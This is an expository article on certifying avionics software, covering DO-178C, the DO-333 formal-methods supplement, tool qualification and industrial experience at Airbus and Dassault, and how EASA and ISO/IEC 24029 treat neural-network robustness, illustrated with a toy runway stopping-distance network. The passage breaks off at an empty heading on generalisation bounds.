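# Formal verification in avionics certification and the ISO/IEC 24029 standards for neural-network robustness

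## How aircraft software gets approved, and what robustness means

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software has a stated property. DO-333, a supplement to the main avionics software standard, DO-178C, lets developers offer such a proof as part of the evidence for approving civil flight software. ISO/IEC 24029 is a newer series of international standards on neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples. It describes how to assess, by proof or by sampling, whether a network keeps performing well when its inputs change.

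DO-178 and the ISO/IEC 24029 series came out of different communities. The first edition of DO-178, from 1982, was meant for software that people write line by line against requirements. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), the overview that opens the ISO/IEC series, cautions that methods for validating other software do not always work for neural networks. An engineer who wants to put a network on an aircraft needs to know both vocabularies, including their different meanings of "robustness".

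### From a hazard to an assurance level

An aviation authority approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, its formal finding that the design meets the airworthiness rules. For large aeroplanes in the United States, the general safety rule for onboard systems is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under this rule, the worse the effect of a failure condition, the rarer it has to be. A failure condition is a state, such as loss of braking, that affects the aircraft or people and that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to. The scale below comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The last column, which follows SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017), adds the assurance level, meaning the rigour that software normally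 needs if it could cause the condition.

| Failure condition | Effect on people | Allowed likelihood | Average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
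| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | Probable | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement | E |

The probabilities are averages over a whole fleet. To calculate one, an analyst predicts how many times the condition will occur over the operating life of all aircraft of the type, then divides by the total hours those aircraft will fly. A type with 1,000 aircraft flying 60,000 hours each accumulates 60 million hours. A condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour would probably never occur in that time, since the expected number of occurrences is 0.06.

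The FAA treats these numbers as guidelines. A calculated value within a factor of three of 10⁻⁹ may still pass. A value below 10⁻⁹ is not enough on its own, because the rule also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe and the agency wants engineering judgment as well as calculations. The agency does not ask for a calculation for minor conditions.

To see how a project gets from a hazard to a software level, suppose a manufacturer wants a cockpit function that estimates, before touchdown, how much runway the aircraft needs to stop. The safety team begins with ARP4761A, a collection of safety assessment methods from the engineering society SAE International. In a functional hazard assessment, the team lists the ways the function can fail and how serious each failure could be. The team might grade loss of the estimate as minor, since the crew can use printed tables instead. An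 estimate that is wrong but looks right could put the aircraft off the end of the runway, so the team might grade that failure as hazardous.

The most severe condition sets the function's level, here B. The engineers who design the system follow SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), known as ARP4754B. They break aircraft requirements down into system requirements, and those into requirements for individual items, each a bounded piece of hardware or software with its own level. For software items, ARP4754B refers developers to DO-178C, and the item's level determines which DO-178C objectives they have to meet.

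The table gives the default level for each condition, but projects can depart from it. If several independent parts would all have to fail to cause the condition, a project may argue for a lower level on some of them, according to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, a vendor's guide of September 2026. The safety analysis must then show that the parts are independent. The level can also vary with the type of aircraft. *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), allows level A, B or C for functions that could lead to a catastrophic condition on vertical take-off aircraft, depending on the aircraft's category.

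### Objectives instead of failure rates

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178C as containing objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that a developer has met the objectives. Level A software has 71 objectives, Level B 69, Level C 62 and Level D 26. Level E has none.

*Making the Implicit Explicit*, by Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center, makes a preliminary sort of the Level A objectives by what each adds to an argument that the software is correct. Only 21 of the 71 appeared to be direct claims or evidence, for example that the executable code complies with its high-level requirements. Another 36 affect how much confidence the argument deserves. One of these requires tests that exercise every statement in the code. Software can be correct even if the tests skipped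 some statements, but a reviewer has less reason to believe it is. The remaining 14 set the context, such as getting the authority's agreement to the plan.

None of this yields a failure rate for the software. Engineers can look up how often a pump or relay breaks and combine such figures into a probability of failure for the system. But software fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code, not because it wears out, and there is no agreed way to calculate a rate for such mistakes, according to Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* (2022).

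Testing cannot supply the number either. Even if failures came at a constant rate, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one test rig. The FAA also accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical for complex, integrated systems. Instead of a number, it accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors. How much of this work they must do depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be.

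DO-178C explicitly states that developing software to a level does not assign it a failure rate, so the table does not mean that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The 10⁻⁹ figure applies to the failure condition on the aircraft. The software level determines how hard the developer has to look for mistakes.

Holloway also points out that DO-178C implicitly assumes that confidence in the software's correctness is enough for confidence that it will not contribute to an unsafe condition. This holds only if the safety team has given the software the right requirements. If the requirements for the stopping-distance function omitted wet runways, flawless Level B code would still give dangerous answers. For the same reason, programmers who add a requirement of their own must send it to the safety team, who check it for new hazards.

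### Who writes the documents, and which of them bind

The FAA in the United States and EASA in the European Union apply the airworthiness rules and certify designs, but other organizations write most of the standards. RTCA, which began as the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, and EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, ran the joint committee that produced DO-178C between March 2005 and November 2011. EUROCAE publishes the identical text as ED-12C. SAE International publishes Aerospace Recommended Practices (ARPs), including ARP4754B, whose EUROCAE equivalent is ED-79B. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards for all kinds of industries through committees of national bodies. Their joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence, which has no part in certifying aircraft,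 prepared the 24029 series.

Applicants must comply with the rule, not with a standard, but an authority may announce that it accepts a particular standard as a means of compliance, or one way to show that the rule has been met. The FAA accepts DO-178C and its supplements in this way. Its circular is neither mandatory nor a regulation, but an applicant who chooses the method must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's parallel document, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), allows an applicant to propose another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it. Few applicants seem to do so; AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide from a maker of software tools, calls DO-178C the primary document by which authorities approve commercial aerospace software.

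Regulators can accept a new edition of a standard long after it is published. SAE published ARP4754B in December 2023, but the FAA's 2011 circular, *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems*, remains active and recognises the previous edition, ARP4754A, from 2010. According to Jama Software, the FAA's 2026 lists of certification issues say that the old circular "addresses required aspects of ARP4754B", which falls short of formal acceptance. EASA went further in its 2024 memorandum, which names ED-79B as the standard EASA currently recognises. However, the memorandum opens with a notice that it is non-binding and is not a formally adopted means of compliance. An aircraft maker starting a project now would do well to agree with its authority on which edition to use before doing the work.

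ISO/IEC 24029 is voluntary. It too counts in a certification project only to the extent that the authority accepts it for that project, alongside whatever EASA and the FAA ask of machine learning in their own documents.

### Neural networks and the two senses of robustness

A neural network is a mathematical function that consists of many simple units with weighted links between them. In a feed-forward network, numbers pass in one direction only, from the inputs through one or more hidden layers to the output. Each hidden unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up together with a constant called a bias, and applies a non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. With one hidden layer, the whole network is

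f(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the list of inputs, W₁ and W₂ hold the weights, b₁ and b₂ hold the biases, and the maximum works on each entry separately. Deeper networks repeat the inner step. A training procedure adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples; no engineer derives them from a requirement. The resulting function consists of straight pieces that meet at bends, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the part of the series on proof, uses the term "piecewise linear" for such networks.

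In DO-178C, robustness means responding correctly to abnormal inputs and conditions. A tester might send a value outside the permitted range or cut off a message halfway through. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* describes the required response as "no untoward behaviour".

Under the ISO/IEC overview's definition, an AI system is robust if it keeps performing equally well whatever happens. This definition is broad enough to include hardware failures, so the two senses of robustness partly overlap, but the series is mostly about changes in the input data. The ISO/IEC part on proof refers to performance under varying conditions, and its examples include random noise, a change of lighting and a patient who lies at a slightly different angle in a scanner. Such inputs need not be abnormal. The concern is that a network gives a good answer for one input and a bad answer for a very similar one.

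The stopping-distance function can have the first kind of robustness and lack the second. Suppose the developer builds it as a network with four hidden units and a single input, the ground speed v in knots. (This is a toy. A real function would also need the aircraft's weight, the wind and the state of the runway.) After training, the network computes a distance in metres:

10·max(0, v) − 800·max(0, v − 140) + 1600·max(0, v − 141) − 800·max(0, v − 142)

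This comes to ten metres per knot at nearly every speed, so it gives 1,400 m at 140 knots and 1,420 m at 142, but 610 m at 141.

The developer surrounds the network with ordinary code that rejects any speed below 0 or above 250 knots, and any message that arrives late or does not contain a number. The crew then sees a failure flag instead of a distance. A tester who sends −20 or 900, or disconnects the sensor, gets the response the requirements specify, so the component is robust in the DO-178C sense. It is not robust in the ISO/IEC sense, because if the sensor reads one knot high during an ordinary approach at 140 knots, the distance estimate falls by more than half, which is an error in the dangerous direction.

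The range check would not catch this fault, because 141 knots is a valid speed. Normal-range tests might find the dip if they included a speed between 140 and 142 knots, but tests at every 10 knots from 100 to 180 would all pass. With four hidden units, a reviewer could still find the fault by reading the weights and checking the three bends. A reviewer could not do this for a network with thousands of units.

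## Using formal proof to approve conventional avionics software

A proof about a program covers every permitted input, including those a tester might not try, such as 141 knots. Engineers could prove properties of hand-written code well before DO-178C, but they had no settled way to get certification credit, which is the authority's acceptance of the proof as evidence for an objective. DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the standard, mentioned formal methods only as a possible alternative method. Joyce (2011) recalls in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that this left the applicant to convince the authority. Airbus did so for the A380 airliner, though apparently with some difficulty.

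DO-333 (published by EUROCAE as ED-216) came out with DO-178C in December 2011 and sets conditions for applicants who use formal methods. It defines a formal method as a formal model combined with a formal analysis. A model is formal if its notation has a mathematically defined syntax and meaning, so source code can count if the language is precise enough. An analysis is formal only if it is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when the property may be false. Projects can use formal methods for a few objectives or for most of them. A developer who writes requirements in a formal notation but does not plan to analyse them formally can ignore the supplement.

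### An overflow in one line of code

Suppose the stopping-distance software reads the ground speed from two sensors and averages the readings, a and b:

average = (a + b) / 2

Each reading is a signed 16-bit integer in units of 1/64 knot, and the processor also adds in 16 bits, so every value must lie between −32,768 and 32,767. If both sensors send 20,000 (312.5 knots), the sum of 40,000 does not fit. On a typical processor it wraps around to 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536, and the computed average is −12,768, or about −200 knots.

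Tests at ordinary landing speeds would all pass. A fast computer could try all 4.3 billion pairs of readings, but a third sensor would multiply the number of combinations by 65,536.

A developer can rule out the overflow by adding a precondition, a condition that must hold whenever the function runs. Here it is |a| ≤ 16,383 and |b| ≤ 16,383. Adding the two inequalities gives

−32,766 ≤ a + b ≤ 32,766

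which fits in 16 bits. This short argument covers more than a billion pairs. The limit could not be any higher, since two readings of 16,384 add up to 32,768, one more than the largest permitted value.

The proof is only useful if the precondition holds on the aircraft. The software already rejects speeds above 250 knots, and 250 × 64 is 16,000, so the existing range check is enough. But the check has to run on each reading before the averaging, because checking only the average would be too late.

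### Choosing a method and declaring it in the plan

A developer using DO-333 starts by declaring its method in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, the document that sets out for the authority how it intends to comply. AdaCore advises sending the justification for the method early, including details from the tool supplier about the mathematics behind the tool. The developer therefore has to choose early among the three classes of analysis in DO-333: deductive methods, abstract interpretation and model checking.

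A deductive tool turns the code and its requirement into logical formulas and tries to derive one from the other. A common technique starts from the property that must hold at the end of a function and works backwards to the condition that must hold at the start. For the averaging function, the tool would have to show that the precondition implies −32,768 ≤ a + b ≤ 32,767. An automated prover usually does this, and an engineer guides it when it can't find a proof. For a loop, the engineer also has to find an invariant, a statement that is true on entering the loop and after every pass, so that the proof can proceed by induction on the number of passes.

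Abstract interpretation runs the program on descriptions of sets of values. The simplest description is an interval. If both readings lie in [−16,383, 16,383], the tool calculates [−32,766, 32,766] for the sum and reports that it cannot overflow. This takes little human effort, but the tool may warn about errors that cannot happen. Suppose the program computes d = a − b and later b + d, which equals a. A tool that uses only intervals adds [−16,383, 16,383] for b to [−32,766, 32,766] for d, gets [−49,149, 49,149] and raises a false alarm, because the interval for d does not record that d depends on b.

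A model checker explores every state a model can reach to check whether a property holds. If the property fails, the checker produces a counterexample showing how. This suits requirements such as "the program never enters error state E". Its weakness is that the number of states grows quickly, so a model with only 32 independent on/off flags has 4.3 billion states.

The table compares the three. Most of its content comes from *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013), an article by engineers from AdaCore, Airbus, Dassault-Aviation and two other French organisations.

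| Method | Well suited to showing | What engineers supply | Usual difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive proof | That a function computes what its requirement states | A contract for each function, loop invariants, some manual proof steps | The prover cannot complete the proof |
| Abstract interpretation | Absence of run-time errors; limits on execution time and memory | Input ranges and some tuning | False alarms |
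| Model checking | That a model never enters a forbidden state | A model, and the property in a formal language | Too many states to explore |

In 2012 NASA's Langley Research Center commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to show how the three classes of method work in practice. In the resulting *DO-333 Certification Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller (2014) applied one method from each class to different aspects of the same dual-channel flight guidance system. The studies focus on the evidence that each method could produce for DO-178C's verification objectives. According to NASA's summary page, *DO-333 Case Studies*, they do not represent a complete certification effort, so they cannot be used to determine whether proof is cheaper than testing or whether an authority would accept the complete set of evidence.

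### Writing requirements that a tool can check

Under DO-178C, developers turn system requirements into high-level software requirements, then a software architecture and low-level requirements, then source code, and finally executable object code, the binary that runs on the aircraft. They must verify each product against the one before it. A project can use formal notation at any of these steps and ordinary English for the rest.

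Low-level requirements are a natural place to start because they describe single functions. The developer writes each one as a contract with a precondition, which must hold when the function is called, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. The postcondition of the averaging function is that the result equals (a + b)/2, rounded towards zero.

*Formalise to automate*, a 2018 Airbus paper by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, gives a real example from a driver that moves data between parts of a computer. One of the driver's functions reports whether a transfer has finished. The function's contract has three cases: if the hardware's busy flag is on, return "busy"; if it is off but the error flag is on, return "error"; if both are off, return "OK". The contract also requires the function to read the hardware register exactly once, since a second read could return a different value.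 The tool proved the function correct without human help. It also checks that the cases in a contract cover every possible starting state.

A proof cannot show that a contract matches what its author meant. DO-333 requires a review or analysis to show that the formal statement is a conservative representation of the informal requirement, so that whatever is true of the formal version is also true of the original. Joyce gives the example of a power supply in which inputs x and y can each turn the power on and input z turns it off. An engineer might simplify the model by leaving out y. A careless version of that model would imply that the power stays off after z until the next x, and an analyst could prove this correctly and still be wrong about the real system. A conservative version would allow the power to come on at any time after z.

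Joyce was a member of the group that drafted the supplement, yet considered it "not entirely clear" how a developer would demonstrate that a model is conservative. A short contract written in the same terms as the English requirement is fairly easy to review, but review gets harder as the two diverge.

Writing formal requirements may be worth the effort even without a proof. In *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, a 2010 description of the draft supplement, Brown, Delseny and colleagues argue that most software errors now come from requirements rather than code, and that formal notation forces the writer to answer questions that would otherwise be left until coding.

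### Justifying soundness and stating assumptions

The developer must also justify that the analysis is sound. According to Joyce, this justification covers the mathematical theory, the software that implements it, any axioms users add and any assumptions about the subject matter. Some popular tools are unsound by design. They find many bugs quickly, but a clean result does not prove that no bugs remain, so DO-333 does not credit it as formal analysis. Another of Joyce's open questions was what evidence of soundness an authority should accept.

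The developer must also describe and justify every assumption. Some concern the physical world, such as the range of values that a sensor can send. Others come from the tools. Airbus proves its contracts with WP, a deductive tool within Frama-C, which is a platform for analysing C programs. To make proofs easier, Airbus runs WP on the assumption that arithmetic never overflows. A proof of the averaging function under this assumption could not rule out overflow, which is the fault in question.

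Airbus therefore runs Astrée, an abstract interpretation tool, to check for overflows. WP also reasons about exact real numbers, while a processor rounds its results, so a third tool, Fluctuat, calculates whether the rounding errors are small enough to ignore. A reviewer who looked only at the WP proof would see none of this and could easily believe the proof covered more than it did.

### Matching each proof to an objective

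A proof earns credit only for a particular objective. Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, sets out which ones a developer can meet with SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proof. Moy manages the product at AdaCore. The objectives come from tables in DO-333 that mirror those in DO-178C:

| What the developer has | Objective it serves | Table in DO-333 |
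|---|---|---|
| Low-level requirements written as contracts | The requirements are accurate, consistent and verifiable, and conform to standards | FM.A-4 |
| Proof that a + b cannot overflow | The source code is accurate and consistent | FM.A-5 |
| Proof that the result is (a + b)/2 | The source code complies with its low-level requirements | FM.A-5 |
| Either proof, plus evidence that compilation preserved the property | The executable code complies with its low-level requirements, or is robust with them | FM.A-6 |

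The overflow proof is therefore evidence that the source code is accurate and consistent. On its own it does not replace any tests, because DO-178C's tests check the executable code. Moy and Ledinot treat freedom from run-time errors as a robustness requirement, so the proof can also count towards the robustness of the executable, but only after the developer has shown that the proved property still holds after compilation.

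For some requirements proof is the better evidence anyway. No finite set of tests can, in general, confirm that something always or never happens.

### Carrying a proof to the executable code

A compiler can introduce errors when it translates source code into executable code. Airbus avoids this problem by analysing the executable directly to calculate the longest time a program can take and the most memory its stack can use. For most other properties, Moy and Ledinot consider proof feasible only on the source code, so the developer has to show that those properties still hold in the executable.

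Developers traditionally trace the executable code back to the source. They avoid language features that make this difficult and choose compiler settings that preserve the program's structure. They could instead produce evidence that the compiler is reliable, but few do because of the effort involved.

Moy proposes a cheaper method, which AdaCore has discussed with the FAA and EASA. SPARK can compile contracts into the program as run-time checks. The developer runs the integration tests with these checks on. If the compiler broke a property the developer had proved, a check would very probably fail. The developer then reruns the tests with the checks off and confirms that the outputs are identical. This evidence is sensible, but it comes from testing and covers only the situations the tests create.

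Moy also wrote that no reasonable approach seemed able to show that a compiler preserves the meaning of a program in all cases. Airbus seems to disagree, since in 2018 it was introducing CompCert, a C compiler with a mathematical proof that the compiled code behaves as the source code specifies. Brahmi and colleagues expected CompCert to remove the need for the tracing that Level A software usually requires.

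### Replacing structural coverage

When developers verify software by testing, DO-178C also calls for them to measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests exercised. If the tests never reach some piece of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. This measure does not apply to a proof, which does not run the code, so DO-333 replaces it with four activities.

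- **Cover each requirement.** The developer proves each requirement completely and verifies every assumption behind the proof.
- **Show that the set of requirements is complete.** Every input condition needs a specified output, and every output needs specified input conditions. The contract for the averaging function does not cover a reading of 20,000, so another requirement must state what the software does with one.
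- **Look for unintended data flow.** The average should depend on a and b and nothing else. If it also changes with the cabin temperature, someone has made a mistake.
- **Look for extraneous code**, which does not trace to any requirement.

Tools can do much of the work in the first three. For example, they can check that the cases of a contract leave no gaps, although no tool can detect a requirement that nobody thought of. For extraneous code, DO-333 calls for a review or a non-formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot explain that computability theory implies any practical tool for finding such code will miss some of it, so people have to look for unreachable code themselves.

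Under the draft that Brown and colleagues describe, a developer who cannot show that the requirements are complete must go back to structural coverage by testing. Joyce worried that this could leave a project doing almost as much testing as before. The drafting group had also concluded that developers could establish coverage of a software component by proof or by testing, but not yet by a mixture. Airbus deals with this by giving each function either a proof or a set of tests that meets the usual coverage criterion.

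Even with formal proof, some testing on the target computer remains. Brown and colleagues expected tests to stay the main way of verifying executable code. AdaCore, by contrast, reads the published supplement as requiring only the tests that show the software is compatible with its hardware, and allowing formal analysis to satisfy every other objective for the executable. Airbus tests more than that. According to Moy and Ledinot, it writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so it still checks them with integration tests, which also cover timing and hardware.

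### Qualifying the tools

A project that uses a prover in place of tests needs a reason to trust it. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, applies when a tool replaces or reduces a process and nobody checks its output by other means. The developer must then qualify the tool by producing evidence that it works as intended. DO-330 has five levels of rigour, of which TQL-1 is the strictest. TQL-1 applies to tools that could insert an error into Level A software, such as code generators, while TQL-5 is for tools that could at worst fail to detect an error. A prover cannot change the flight software, so it belongs towards the less strict end of the scale.

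A tool is qualified only for one project and one specific credit. A supplier can sell a "qualifiable" tool with supporting documents, but AdaCore points out that nobody can sell a qualified one, because some objectives depend on how the project uses the tool.

When DO-333 came out, hardly anyone had qualified a formal tool. NASA Langley, encouraged by the FAA, funded a feasibility study that Kestrel Technology led from 2014 to 2016, with Honeywell and Smart Information Flow Technologies as subcontractors. As NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes, the team first examined three categories of formal tool for soundness problems that might affect qualification. It then simulated the qualification of Java PathFinder, a model checker, and CodeHawk, an abstract interpretation engine. Finally, it looked at ways to reduce the risk of using several tools in a chain, as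 Airbus does. In a parallel study for NASA, Rockwell Collins simulated the qualification of another model checker, Kind 2.

The studies gave applicants worked examples to copy, but the qualifications were simulated, so they are weak evidence of how an authority would respond to a real application.

Repeating the qualification also takes work. The evidence holds only for a particular set of options on a particular kind of machine, and a large company may have many combinations. Airbus wrote software that detects a new combination and automatically runs the qualification tests for it.

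### Industrial experience

The best evidence on costs comes from Dassault-Aviation and Airbus. Both reports are by people who developed or promoted the methods.

Since 2004 Dassault has experimented with proof on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets, to show that abnormal inputs cannot violate a few hundred internal conditions. Most of these conditions are limits on the range of a variable. The software units average about 50,000 lines of C. Frama-C's abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the conditions, and deductive proof established the rest. Setting this up took an expert about a month. It then saved about a person-month on each software release, so the method needs more than one release to save time overall. The saving is relative to manual analysis, because Dassault had never tested these conditions, judging such tests costly and inconclusive.

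Airbus began moving formal tools from research to its development teams in 2001. It has since replaced some unit testing (the testing of individual functions) with "unit proof" on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, even counting the extra analysis of compiled code, but they give no figure.

By 2018, verification made up about 70% of Airbus's software development costs, and the company was redesigning its whole process around formal contracts. It wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. Brahmi and colleagues acknowledged that Airbus had not reached this target. They expected savings of 50% on the first two projects but did not yet have firm productivity measurements.

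Despite this, no certification project had acknowledged using DO-333 by February 2017, according to Moy. This is partly because Airbus had obtained its A380 credit under DO-178B, before the supplement existed, and because companies can use formal tools without claiming credit for them. Moy mainly blamed a lack of consensus about how to apply the supplement. *An experimental Study using ACSL and Frama-C to formulate and verify Low-Level* (Dordowsky, 2015), which tried Frama-C on requirements from a real DO-178C project at the German company ESG, also described formal methods as "not yet mainstream".

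The picture had changed by the time of a later Airbus presentation, by Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues (2020), in *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering*. Three new avionics products were using the redesigned process, which had become mandatory for all new in-house avionics software. The presentation lists CompCert as contributing to compliance with DO-333, and reports that the authority had accepted the projects' plans. Its figures, after two years of use, are:

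| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Developers who had used the process | About 60 |
| C functions | 3,315 |
| C functions verified by proof | 98.5% |
| C functions that needed hand-written loop invariants | 336 (10%) |
| C functions that needed some manual proof steps | 75 (2.3%) |
| Assembly routines, verified by testing | 230 |

Airbus tested about 50 C functions that were too awkward to prove, for example because they used linked lists. With the assembly routines counted too, proof covered roughly 92% of the code units. (The assembly routines are listed in the slides as 0.65% of the total, but the counts work out at about 6.5%.) This was better than the prediction in the 2018 paper that proof would cover about 90% of the implementation.

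This is good evidence that unit proof works on real avionics software, and that ordinary developers can do it after 12 days of training. It is weaker evidence about certification, because accepting a plan means that the authority agrees to the method in advance, and the first products were still in development when Airbus presented the figures. The slides also do not state how much money the process saved.

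It is also unclear how easily other companies could do what Airbus did. Airbus had nearly two decades of experience and had built its own specification languages and compilers. Even so, some of its developers wrote the code before the contract, and some designs took more rework than expected. AdaCore's guide still describes the industry's experience of replacing tests with formal analysis as "somewhat limited".

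## What aviation authorities ask of a trained network

Airbus can prove its C functions correct because each one has a contract, but a neural network's hidden units have none, since training sets their weights. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the usual links between one level of requirements and the next "are broken" because the lowest level is the trained network itself.

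### Where DO-178C loses its force

Suppose the stopping-distance network must estimate the distance to within 50 m of the true value. Under DO-178C, the developer should write low-level requirements that specify how the parts of the software achieve this. Here the parts are hidden units with weights such as −800 and 1600. The developer could write "the third output weight shall be 1600" and trace a line of code to it, but that only copies the result of the training. In a network with thousands of weights, a reviewer can't judge whether such a requirement helps meet the higher-level one, so meeting the objectives on low-level requirements and traceability produces paperwork but very little confidence in the network.

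Structural coverage has a different problem, which is that it becomes too easy. Engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace point out that a single test case can reach 100% (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). The code that runs a network is a short loop, which for the stopping-distance network might be:

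for each hidden unit: s = w·v + b; if s > 0 then h = s, else h = 0; total = total + u·h

Here w and b are the unit's weight and bias, and u is its output weight. In a test at 120 knots, s is 120 for the first unit and −20, −21 and −22 for the others. The network correctly gives 1,200 m. The test runs every statement and takes both branches of the "if", which satisfies even the Level A criterion because each decision in the code has only one condition. Despite this full coverage, the test does not check the network's answer at 141 knots, which is 610 m.

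Coverage also no longer helps find unintended functions. If a programmer had written a special case for 141 knots, it would have its own branch, and the coverage report would probably show that branch as untested. The network's dip comes from weights that the program also uses when its answers are right, so it has no branch of its own.

Some of the activities that DO-333 substitutes for coverage would not help either. A search for extraneous code would find nothing, because every line of the loop is necessary. A complete proof of the accuracy requirement would expose the dip, but someone would first have to state the requirement in a form that a tool can check against the network.

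The FAA considers "innocuity" the largest challenge for AI. The term roughly means that anything the implementation does beyond its intended behaviour causes no unacceptable harm. The agency also warns that anomalous behaviour in a learned component may not be identifiable, which makes the effects of failures hard to analyse.

### What still applies to the inference code

The FAA separates the trained model, which is "just a mathematical function" and needs new methods, from its implementation on the aircraft, which is "entirely traditional". For the implementation, the developer freezes the weights, treats the description of the network as the requirement, and shows that the code computes what it describes. The code can be traced to that description, but not to higher-level requirements.

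EASA takes much the same view in Issue 02 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). Objective IMP-05 calls for ordinary development assurance of the inference model, the fixed network that runs on the aircraft. For software, this means following the guidance through which EASA already recognises DO-178C. The source code must still comply with its low-level requirements and be accurate and consistent, and the executable must still respond safely to abnormal inputs and fit the time and memory available. Quality assurance still applies, as does configuration management, which now also covers the data sets and the tools that transformed them.

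The proofs described under DO-333 are still useful for this part of the work. A deductive tool could prove that the loop computes the network's formula, and abstract interpretation could show that no sum overflows. Both proofs could succeed on the stopping-distance network, which would then return 610 m at 141 knots, as its formula specifies.

EASA expects some additions to existing guidance. The software guidance may need more on memory management. The hardware guidance covers custom chips and conventional processors but not graphics processors, whose internal timing can be hard to predict.

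### The W-shaped process

EASA proposes "learning assurance" to cover what the traditional objectives miss. This means planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The trained network must also generalise to new data and be sufficiently robust.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down the left side from aircraft to item and verification going up the right. EASA adds a second V to make a W. The developer starts with requirements for the "AI/ML constituent", which is the network and the ordinary software around it, such as a check that rejects speeds above 250 knots. The developer then collects and prepares data, chooses a type of model, trains it, and reaches the middle peak of the W by verifying the trained model on held-out data.

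The developer then converts the model into a form that the aircraft's computer can run and verifies it again there. Finally, the whole constituent goes through the usual system-level verification. If test results are poor, the team may have to return to earlier steps, including work on the data. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, because the test data is no longer independent once the team has used the results to adjust the network.

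The table lists the objectives most relevant to robustness. In their codes, DA refers mainly to requirements, DM to data, LM to learning and IMP to implementation.

| Objective | What the applicant must do | Evidence EASA anticipates | Are formal methods named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA-03 | Define the constituent's operational design domain | Operating parameters, their ranges and how they depend on each other | No |
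| DM-06 | Separate the training, validation and test data | For safety-related uses, a test set with no data point in common with the others | No |
| DM-07 | Verify the data | Checks of completeness, representativeness, accuracy, traceability and independence | No |
| LM-04, LM-14 | Give quantified generalisation bounds and check them | Statistical bounds, then results on the test set | No |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | The effect of changes in training data, starting weights or settings | No |
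| LM-12 | Verify the trained model's stability over the whole domain | Verification cases with input fluctuations such as sensor noise | No |
| LM-13 | Verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions | Edge cases, inputs from outside the expected distribution, adversarial cases | Yes, as "promising" |
| IMP-06 | Show that conversion has not harmed the model's properties | A list of properties to preserve, and specific methods to verify them | Yes, as an example of methods expected to be necessary |
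| IMP-09, IMP-10 | Repeat the stability and robustness work on the inference model | Similar cases to LM-12 and LM-13 | No |

These are objectives, and the evidence column describes what EASA calls anticipated means of compliance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not specify tools and processes, which leaves open how an applicant achieves many of the objectives.

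### Evidence about the data

The operational design domain defines the conditions in which the network is supposed to work. A real stopping-distance network might have four parameters: speed, weight, wind and runway condition. Its domain might include speeds from 100 to 180 knots, with an upper limit that depends on the weight. The network's domain can be narrower than the range of conditions in which the whole system operates, but the constituent must then detect inputs outside the network's domain.

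EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the examples in each. With four parameters and 20 intervals per parameter, there are 20⁴, or 160,000, boxes, each spanning four knots of speed. A box from 140 to 144 knots could hold hundreds of examples, all above 142, and the count would not show that the lower half of the box was empty. With 80 intervals per parameter, each box would span one knot, but there would be 41 million boxes. EASA accepts that completeness needs case-by-case assessment and, usually, extensive expert judgment. It has looked to its MLEAP research project for better methods.

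A data set could fill every box and still be unrepresentative if it contained far too few landings in the conditions crews meet most often. For simple parameters such as altitude, EASA mentions standard statistical tests that compare the distribution in the data with the expected one. These tests may not be enough for images, since nobody can list every possible background.

### Generalisation bounds

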